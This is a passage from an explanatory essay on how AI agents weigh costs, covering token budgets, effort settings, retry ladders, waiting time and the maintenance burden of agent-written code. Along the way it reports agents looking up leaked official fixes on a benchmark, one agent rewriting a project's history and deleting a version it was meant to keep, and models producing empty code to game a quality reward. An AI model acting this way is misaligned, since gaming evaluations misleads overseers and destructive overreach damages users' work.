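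The researchers then had the harness report, after every tool result, how much of each allowance the agent had used and how much remained. With an allowance of 10, the agent now did about as well as it had with 100, for 31% less money. It cost 1.6 cents more per question than the agent with the same allowance and no display, and was 2.5 percentage points more accurate, so the display is worthwhile only if a right answer is worth more than 64 cents.

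The display also came with advice for the agent to try three to five varied searches at a time while at least 70% of the allowance remained, and a single, tightly focused one when less than 30% did. Liu and colleagues didn't separate the effects of the numbers and the advice, so some of the improvement may come from the judgment of the people who wrote the advice.

The benefit was much larger in their coding test. Gemini 3 Flash attempted 500 real software problems with at most 50 tool calls each. It solved 36.8% of them without the display and 55.4% with it, but in both cases it averaged about 46 calls and 19 cents per problem. An average so close to the limit suggests that many runs without the display ended before the agent finished its fix. With 70 calls allowed, the improvement shrank to seven percentage points.

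Telling an agent its budget can also lead it to spend far more. Liu and colleagues built a more elaborate version that checks its own answers and starts new attempts until one of its allowances runs out. With each allowance set at 100, it made 87 searches per question and got 24.6% right, at a cost of $1.10. It spent about a dollar more per question than the basic agent and scored 12 percentage points higher, so the extra spending was worthwhile only if a right answer was worth more than about $8. Its instructions gave it no reason to leave any allowance unused, whatever a search cost.

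### What more effort buys

A user who chooses an effort setting has to decide how much work a job deserves before anyone knows how hard it is. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, measured how often that decision wastes money. They ran eight models at several effort levels: three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and the open models GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They tested the models on competition maths problems, graduate-level science questions, 89 command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench), and 44 software problems from SWE-Bench Pro.

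Models usually solved more tasks with more effort, but they sometimes failed tasks they had solved with less. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra high on Terminal-Bench, it gained five tasks and lost eight. Each model tried each task only once per level, so luck could account for many of the losses. Sun and colleagues also analysed another group's data, which had four attempts per level at 113 software tasks. In that data, Sonnet 5 gained seven tasks and lost 12 at the same step, counting a task as lost only if all four attempts failed. They found that such reversals were about as common as chance would produce, and they don't claim that more effort makes a model worse at particular tasks. Even so, an unlucky failure costs a user who pays for a single run more at extra high than at low.

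The clearest waste was on easy tasks. On tasks that a model could solve at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Sol's increase on the software problems was less extreme. Its average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24, partly because it made 28 model calls instead of 15 and so reread its history more often. The models could have stopped at any level once they had finished, but they mostly didn't. The effort setting acted more like a multiplier on all their work than a maximum that only hard tasks would reach.

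Turning reasoning off could also be expensive, because the model could take many more steps. On tasks it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.6 times as much with no reasoning as at low effort, and made 21.5 calls instead of 5.4.

Higher effort partly changed how Sol worked. The original SWE-Bench Pro accidentally included the projects' later history, where an agent could find the official fix. Sol looked it up on 16% of problems at low effort and 75% at extra high. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol's success at extra high fell from 77% to 59%, the same as at low effort. Anyone who had relied on the original results to justify the higher price would have been paying partly for Sol to look up the official fix more often.

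The model also checked its work more at higher effort, both on tasks it solved at the lowest and highest settings and on tasks it failed at both. The extra checking did not always prevent mistakes. In a job to clean up a project's files, GLM-5.2 passed at a lower effort level. At maximum effort it checked its work more, but it also rewrote the project's history and deleted a version it was supposed to keep.

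### Choosing a level

Sun and colleagues described each task to the models, warned them that thinking longer takes more time and money, and told them to pick the lowest thinking level at which they would still succeed. The models' choices were not consistently better than picking a level at random. The instruction to save money was clear, but the models couldn't judge from the description alone how hard a task would be.

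Under a rule the researchers call naïve laddering, the model first tries a problem at the lowest level, and starts again at the highest only if an outside check finds that the attempt failed. This matched or beat always using the highest level, for every model on every benchmark. The median saving was 25% on the maths problems, 42% on the science questions and 16% on the corrected software problems.

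On Terminal-Bench, all eight models solved more tasks this way, but costs fell for only four, and the bill for DeepSeek V4 Flash rose by 88%. The user pays for both attempts whenever the low one fails. If a low attempt costs a quarter as much as a high one, trying it first therefore saves money only if it succeeds more than a quarter of the time, assuming the high attempts it avoids cost about the average.

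A second attempt is also an advantage in its own right, so comparing the ladder with one attempt at high effort flatters it. A fairer comparison gives every policy a second try after a failure. These are the results for Sol on the 113 software tasks:

| First attempt, then retry | Tasks solved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low, then low | 59.6% | $1.69 |
| Low, then extra high | 76.8% | $3.80 |
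| Extra high, then extra high | 79.9% | $6.04 |

Moving from the first policy to the second costs about $12 for each additional task solved, and moving from the second to the third costs more than $70. A user who values a solved task at $30 should choose the ladder, and one who values it at $100 should pay for extra high both times.

The method depends on the outside check. Benchmarks include one, but a request for a marketing plan doesn't. If the check misses a failure, the ladder stops at the cheap attempt and returns faulty work.

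### The cost of waiting

A cheaper run isn't cheaper for the user if it takes much longer. Sun and colleagues therefore estimate a total cost:

total cost = API bill + w × N ÷ (3600 × r)

The total cost is the API charge for tokens plus the value of the time the user spends waiting. The waiting time is the number of tokens the model writes divided by the number it writes per second. If a model writes 36,000 tokens at 100 tokens per second, the user waits six minutes. At $33.54 an hour, the average wage in the United States, that wait adds $3.35.

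For GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench, waiting made up over 80% of the total cost at every setting compared. Starting at the low setting instead of always using extra high reduced Terra's bill by only 4.8%, but reduced the total cost by 19.5%. For Luna, starting low raised the bill by 8.2% but still lowered the total cost by 5.1%.

These estimates assume that the user does nothing else while the model writes. On that assumption, Sol's $1.24 run on the software problems becomes $4.62, with 73% of it for waiting. If the user gets on with other work and loses only a quarter of the time, the total is about $2.09, with 40% for waiting. If the user is asleep, the total is just the $1.24 bill. The 80% figure is therefore best read as applying to someone who is watching the screen. However, the formula understates the wait because it leaves out the time that tools take to run, which can be long in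 coding.

### Paying for work that nobody can judge

Sun and colleagues call reasoning effort a credence good, a term the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. A shopper can inspect a shirt before buying it, and a diner can judge a meal after eating it. But a car owner may never find out whether a repair required a new part, because the car might have run just as well without it.

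After a successful run at high effort, the user doesn't know whether low effort would have been enough, and running the job again to find out would rarely be worth the money. The provider often knows more than the user, and one that charges by the token can profit from selling too much. Sun and colleagues want providers to make charges for reasoning verifiable and to specify what each effort level controls. That would help against overcharging, but a user who could verify that a job took 12,000 reasoning tokens still wouldn't know whether 1,000 would have been enough.

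The comparison fits a person with one job better than a company with thousands. A company can run a sample of its usual jobs at every effort level and compare success with cost, as Anthropic advises its customers to do. It won't know whether any particular run needed high effort, but it can learn whether high effort is worth the cost on average. It has to repeat the test for each new model, because levels with the same name can mean different amounts of work. The student with $2 left can't run this test and has to rely on the default.

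### Whether rationing loses more than it saves

Computing is often cheap compared with the work it supports, which is one reason to object to limits altogether. A firm that stops an engineer's agent to save $10 in tokens may lose an hour of work worth $60. A cap can also waste money already spent. If a job costs $10 and the cap is $8, the user pays $8 and may get nothing usable.

The objection is correct about many individual runs, but a cap helps mainly by limiting a few very expensive ones. Suppose a company starts 100 runs. Ninety-seven each cost $6 and produce work worth $10. Two hard ones each cost $40 and produce work worth $100. The last gets stuck in a loop, costs $500 before anyone notices, and produces nothing of value.

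| | No cap | Stop at $30 | Stop at $30 and ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $1,162 | $672 | $692 |
| Value of the results | $1,170 | $970 | $1,170 |
| Gain | $8 | $298 | $478 |

The $30 cap ruins both of the most valuable runs, but the company is still $290 better off. If fewer than about one run in 260 looped, the same cap would lose money. The objection is therefore strong against tight caps on ordinary work, where the jobs that hit the limit are often the ones most worth finishing, but weak against a cap set well above what a normal job needs.

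In the last column, the harness pauses each run at $30 until someone decides whether to continue it. That person reviews the three paused runs, extends the two hard ones and ends the one stuck in a loop. The extra $180 is well worth a few minutes of their time, provided they actually review the runs.

### Limits that stretch

The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied state-owned firms in socialist economies. These firms had budgets on paper, but when they overspent, the state usually covered the loss with subsidies, tax relief or easy credit. Kornai called this a soft budget constraint. He argued that managers who expected a rescue gave less attention to prices, because a higher price no longer threatened the firm.

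A soft budget constraint, in Kornai's sense, depends on what happens after the limit is reached, so even a hard cap can be one. Albergotti's balance was soft because it refilled automatically. Task budgets can be soft in a similar way. If the budget runs out and the user types "Continue", the model gets a fresh one, although the countdown currently still includes earlier history that remains in the prompt. If the user always types it, the run has no overall limit.

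Each extension can be worth paying for even when the job as a whole loses money. If a run has used $30, needs another $10 and will produce something worth $15, the user should pay the $10, because stopping won't recover the $30, but the job still loses $25. Models also tend to underestimate how much work remains, so the agent may well ask for another $10 later. The user can guard against this by deciding before the run how many extensions to allow, and by asking for evidence of progress before granting one.

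Unlike Kornai's managers, a language model doesn't remember earlier rescues, so a user who always pays can't make it careless. But training could make it careless if the software extended every run that reached its limit and didn't reduce the reward. The people around the model can become careless too. An employee whose manager approves every request for more tokens has little reason to check what the agent is doing.

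### Which part is sensitive to the cost

When a limit keeps an agent's spending down, it isn't obvious what is cost-sensitive. Suppose a harness runs each task at low effort first and retries failures at extra high. If the price of extra high rose tenfold, the harness would still retry every failed task at that setting, and the model would work exactly as before. The rule doesn't respond to prices, even if whoever chose it compared them.

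The arrangement does respond to cost when it includes a person. A manager who sees the monthly bill and changes the retry from extra high to medium makes the whole system do less as the cost rises. The response is slow, though, because the manager acts on last month's prices, and a loop can run thousands of times before the next bill arrives.

Under a task budget, by contrast, the developer decides how much the job deserves and the model decides what to leave out. Each has information the other lacks, since the developer doesn't know which of 40 files contains the fault, and the model has no information about what $5 means to the person paying. Together they can pass the behavioural tests, but the countdown shows tokens remaining, not money, so the user's money affects the model's choices only through the budget the developer set.

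A model that itself weighs costs should keep doing so when it is moved from one product to another, but savings that came from a step limit or a manager who reads the bills won't carry over. The same model might cost $6 a run at a company with a sensible cap and $500 on a home computer with automatic refills, so buyers can't infer much about their own bills from someone else's.

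## The cost of maintaining code later

A coding agent can stay within its budget, pass every test and still leave people worse off, because somebody may have to change its code later. This maintenance cost is the hardest for a model to weigh, because it has no listed price and usually falls on someone else months later, when the model gets no signal of it.

### Technical debt

Programmers often call this burden technical debt. Cunningham (1992) introduced the comparison in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, which describes software for managing short-term investments. He wrote that shipping the first version of code "is like going into debt". A little debt speeds up development and does no harm if the team soon repays it with a rewrite. Until then, every minute people spend on the not-quite-right code counts as interest, and enough unpaid debt can bring a whole engineering organisation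 to a standstill.

The debt comparison suited Cunningham's team, which was small and whose members all had a general knowledge of the whole program. The people who took a shortcut also had to do the extra work it caused later. *Managing Technical Debt*, a later article on the idea, points out that whoever takes on the debt can usually pass it to someone else, and that developers rewarded for speed may have changed jobs before the extra work is needed. Unlike a bank, which agrees to a loan and sets its terms, the programmers who inherit the code have no say in the shortcut.

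Unlike a loan, which has to be repaid, technical debt disappears when someone deletes the code. Whether a shortcut is worth taking therefore depends on how long the code will last.

### When a shortcut pays

Suppose a shortcut saves 20 minutes now but adds 10 minutes to each later change, and people expect to make 12 changes over the next year. If they keep the code, the shortcut costs them 120 minutes. With p as the chance that they keep it for the year, and ignoring the chance that they delete it partway through, the shortcut pays only if

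p × 120 < 20

which means that p must be below one in six.

| Code | Chance of keeping it | Minutes saved now | Expected minutes lost later | Take the shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script to rename a folder of photos | 2% | 20 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Prototype for a demonstration | 30% | 20 | 36 | No |
| Payment system | 98% | 20 | 117.6 | No |

The same model should therefore write quick code for the photos and careful code for the payments. The prototype is a harder case, because its user may sincerely expect to throw it away. *Managing Technical Debt* warns that many short-term prototypes end up with customers, so an agent shouldn't treat the word "prototype" as proof that nobody will maintain the code. Some code is disposable, though. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub, notes that agents make code so easy to write that developers can try several versions of a solution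 before choosing one. Careful structure would be wasted on the versions they reject.

An agent that can't tell whether the user will keep the code can ask. If the chance is 50%, the best choice without asking is to write the careful version, which takes an extra 20 minutes. If the agent asks first, it needs those 20 minutes only half the time. This saves 10 minutes on average, and the user needs perhaps half a minute to answer.

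Rewriting the code promptly, as Cunningham recommends, makes shortcuts safer. If someone can replace the shortcut in 30 minutes as soon as it becomes clear that the code will stay, the shortcut adds at most 30 minutes of later work instead of 120, and it saves time on average whenever the chance of keeping the code is below two in three. This requires somebody to know that the shortcut exists, so an agent can help by mentioning in its final message what it skipped and roughly how long a repair would take.

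These sums also give everyone's time the same value. If the user's time is worth $30 an hour and the later programmer's is worth $60, the shortcut saves $10 and costs $120 if the code survives, so the threshold falls to one in twelve.

### Why training, prices and limits miss this cost

Training usually ends before any maintenance begins. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), developers widely regard test results as the most reliable reward for software tasks. Two solutions that pass the tests earn the same reward, even if one will take people an extra 120 minutes to maintain. A length penalty can make that solution score higher. If the more maintainable solution needs 2,000 more tokens and the penalty is 0.00001 per token, it scores 0.02 less, so training favours the one that is harder to maintain.

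Developers could reward code quality directly, but a model may find an easier way to earn that reward. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve AI-written code, describes a training method called REAL. REAL's creators found that a model rewarded only for quality produced empty code or comments, which score well because they contain nothing to criticise. Other researchers have trained models to judge how readable and maintainable code is, but the review found no well-documented study that used such a judge as a training reward and then measured the result independently.

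A reward that better reflected the cost of maintenance would depend on a later task. The training software could have an agent extend the finished code and give the first attempt credit if the extension succeeds. If careful code made the extension five percentage points more likely to succeed, and that success counted as much as the first, the gain of 0.05 would outweigh the 0.02 penalty. But every attempt would need at least one more run, and a few simulated changes can't reproduce years of maintenance by people.

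To state a price in the prompt, someone has to estimate it first. A user may know that the code will handle payments and that the team changes it every month, but not how many minutes a copied block of code will add to each change. *Managing Technical Debt* similarly notes that it can be hard to know in advance which debts will cost the most. The agent can still work out part of the answer from the project's history. If people edited a file 40 times last year, they will probably edit it again.

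A token limit counts the tokens that careful code uses now but not the work it saves later. An agent near the end of its allowance therefore has a reason to take a shortcut, even in a payment system. At $40 per million tokens, writing 2,000 fewer tokens saves 8 cents. If the shortcut is the one in the example, it then takes up two hours of a programmer's time over the year, worth $120 at $60 an hour, but the harness's records would still show an economical run.

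### Would a maintainer accept the code?

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) examines how much automated checks miss. METR, which evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three open-source projects without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Most of the changes had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software problems.

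The maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past. METR adjusted for this strictness and still found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

Only some of the rejections were about maintenance burden. Maintainers complained about wordy code and ignored conventions, but they also found changes that broke other code or didn't solve the problem. The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. The experiment is good evidence that passing tests isn't enough for the people who maintain the code. It provides little evidence about whether the agents would have taken more care with longer-lived code, because METR didn't vary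 how long the code would last.

### Agents that extend their own code

In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents using 15 models wrote 36 programs from scratch and then extended them as the requirements changed, over 196 stages in total. One program, for example, searched source code, first in Python only, then in more languages and with more kinds of search. Each stage began in a new session, so the agent had its earlier code but no memory of writing it.

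The researchers tracked what they call erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. A function is a named block of code, and its complexity score counts the separate paths through it. They weight each function as follows:

weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

Functions with a complexity above 10 count as eroded. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, which gives it a weight of 200, and ten functions with a complexity of 2 and 25 lines, which weigh 10 each. The eroded function makes up 200 of the total weight of 300, so the program's erosion is 67%. The agents' programs average about the same, compared with 34% for 473 human-maintained Python projects. Erosion rose over the series in 77% of the agents' programs, and the share of wordy or duplicated code rose in about as many.

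In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 gave each of seven command-line options its own pair of nearly identical branches instead of writing one helper for all of them. Over eight stages, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240. Adding another pair of branches may well have been the quickest choice each time, but it left a longer function to read in every later session.

The average cost of a stage more than doubled from the first to the last. Poor structure may have contributed, but the programs also grew and took on harder requirements, and the experiment had no clean version for comparison.

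Orlanski and colleagues also changed the prompt. The basic version told agents only to solve the problem and keep track of the other software their program needed. One alternative listed bad habits to avoid, and another required a written plan. These are the results for GPT-5.5, the model that passed the most stages:

| Prompt | Stages that passed every test | Average erosion | Cost per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
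| Solve the problem | 14.8% | 49% | $1.51 |
| Avoid the listed habits | 9.2% | 21% | $1.68 |
| Plan first | 8.2% | 29% | $1.61 |

The model could evidently write less eroded code than it did by default, so the default reflects how it chose to work as well as what it could do. But the cleaner programs cost more and passed fewer stages, so the basic prompt may have suited a user who needed a working program that day. The prompts also improved the code's initial quality more than its later trend, and quality generally kept declining at about the same rate. An agent can follow an instruction to write clean code without weighing future costs, just as it can obey a budget without weighing money.

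### What inherited code does to the next task

Untidy code matters only if it makes later work harder. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents' code does so. They removed the contents of functions from real projects and had agents write replacements, which had to pass all the tests the original code had passed. An agent then attempted the same follow-up task twice, once starting from the human code and once from the agent's.

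Building on the agent's code instead of human code lowered the success rate in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Each attempt ran only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The usual measures of complexity mostly did not explain the gap. When only the human code led to success, the agent's code was more likely to differ subtly in how it checked inputs and handled errors.

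Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, used longer histories. They took 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects and had the agent attempt each later task both on code with the developers' earlier changes and on code with its own. An attempt succeeded if the agent completed the new task and the code passed the tests for all the earlier ones.

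| State of the agent's earlier code | Pairs of runs | Success from the developers' code | Success from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Already fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes every earlier test | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The gap in the middle row is partly automatic, since an old failure counts against the new run unless the agent happens to fix it. But agents also completed the new task itself 7.6 percentage points less often when they started from faulty code. When the earlier code worked, starting from it put them at no measurable disadvantage.

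In one case that resembles the shortcut in the example, the task was to make a scheduling program work with a newer version of Python. The developer added a definition that covered the whole file, while the agent rewrote only the calls in the one function that the task used. The agent later solved another task when it started from the developer's code, but failed the same task when it started from its own.

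The two experiments seem to conflict, because Patel and colleagues found a disadvantage even in code that passed its tests. Both could be right if the harm comes mainly from faulty behaviour, which tests don't always catch, and much less from untidy structure. Pan and colleagues also used small changes, typically about 17 lines in the developers' version, and a bad design can do less damage in a small change.

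Neither experiment can show that agents are indifferent to later maintenance work. In the study by Pan and colleagues, the agents never saw the tests they had failed, and nobody asked them to repair old faults, so an agent could care about the next programmer and still leave a bug it didn't know about.

None of these studies kept the task the same and changed only the future of the code, which a test for sensitivity would require. Researchers could tell one agent that the user will delete the program tonight, and another that a team of six will change it every month. An agent would pass the test of direction if it took fewer shortcuts in the second case. To pass the test of amount in the example above, it would have to switch when the chance of keeping the code reached about one in six.

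### AI-written code in real projects

Experiments usually leave out the people who review and repair code. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) looked for lasting problems in public GitHub projects. They collected about 302,600 changes that five AI coding tools made in 6,299 projects, ran automatic checks on the code before and after each change, and checked whether the problems they found were still in the latest version.

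The changes had introduced 484,366 problems, and 22.7% of those the researchers could track remained in the code. Most were minor, such as unused variables, but some kept programs from working. In Intel's librealsense project, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined, and a human maintainer added the definition three weeks later.

The totals are less bad than they seem. AI-written changes removed slightly more of the minor problems than they added, although they added more errors and security problems than they removed. Liu and colleagues had no matching set of human-written changes, so their figures can't show that people do better. A problem that remains may also create no extra work if nobody opens the file again.

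*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares coding agents with people. It covers 37,623 proposed changes, about 4,000 of them by people working in the same projects, and follows the accepted ones for 90 days, which is a short time for code that may last ten years. On several measures of quality and maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from the people. A company worried about later maintenance may therefore gain more from choosing its agent carefully than from going back to human authors.

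Few studies measure the effort of maintaining code later. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review of earlier research, found that researchers typically judged maintainability from features of the code rather than from the effort later changes took. Those features can't show whether the code's author gave future maintenance the right weight. A crude script that someone deletes the same evening would score badly, though writing it quickly was the right decision.

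### Will cheaper agents shrink the cost?

If agents also maintain the code, people may not have to spend 10 extra minutes on each change. An agent will read the ugly code instead, and the user will pay a little more for tokens. This is a serious objection to worrying about maintenance at all, and the evidence on tokens partly supports it.

For *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) made a cleaner and a messier version of each of six projects, with both versions behaving identically. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version. It succeeded about equally often on both, but on the cleaner code it read 7.1% fewer tokens, wrote 8.5% fewer, and returned to files it had already edited about a third less often. Results varied widely between tasks. On 11 of the 27 main tasks, Claude Code had to read more in the cleaner version,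 sometimes because the clean-up had spread the logic over more places. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells tools for checking code quality and so has an interest in the answer.

Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, found a larger difference in 465 real changes written by agents. They had other agents review and fix each change, then compared the tokens used with a code quality score from 1 to 10. Each extra point was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens, depending on the model. This implies about 22% to 35% fewer tokens for a typical healthy change (9.7) than for a typical unhealthy one (2.8). File size explained most of the link, so raising the score without making files smaller might save little. One of the researchers works at CodeScene, the company behind the score.

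Poor code costs money because reading makes up most of an agent's bill, but the amounts are small next to the value of a person's time. A 7% saving from cleaning up much of a project is 42 cents on a $6 run, or about $5 over 12 later changes. A single shortcut would usually cost far less than that. If it saves a user 20 minutes, worth $10, and agents make all the later changes successfully, the shortcut is worth taking even if the code is certain to survive.

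That calculation speeds up maintenance but not the writing of careful code, which agents can also do. Suppose they do everything ten times faster, so that the shortcut saves two minutes now and adds one minute to each of the 12 changes. If the code survives, the shortcut adds 12 minutes in total, so the threshold is still a one in six chance of survival. Less time is at stake, but the right choice is the same. If faster changes lead people to make 36 of them instead of 12, the threshold falls to one in eighteen, and shortcuts become harder to justify. The objection works only if later changes speed up more than writing careful code does, without becoming much more frequent.

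It also assumes that no person needs to understand the code. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite an earlier study in which developers lost an average of 23% of their working time to technical debt. They also describe a company where AI tools roughly doubled the number of changes each engineer produced. Automated review took over much of the checking, but the load on each remaining human reviewer also roughly doubled.

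If a shortcut adds one minute to a reviewer's work on each of 12 changes, and the reviewer earns $60 an hour, it costs $12 of their time, more than twice the $5 in tokens. An agent that counted only the cost of what the next agent would have to read would therefore take too many shortcuts in code that people still check.
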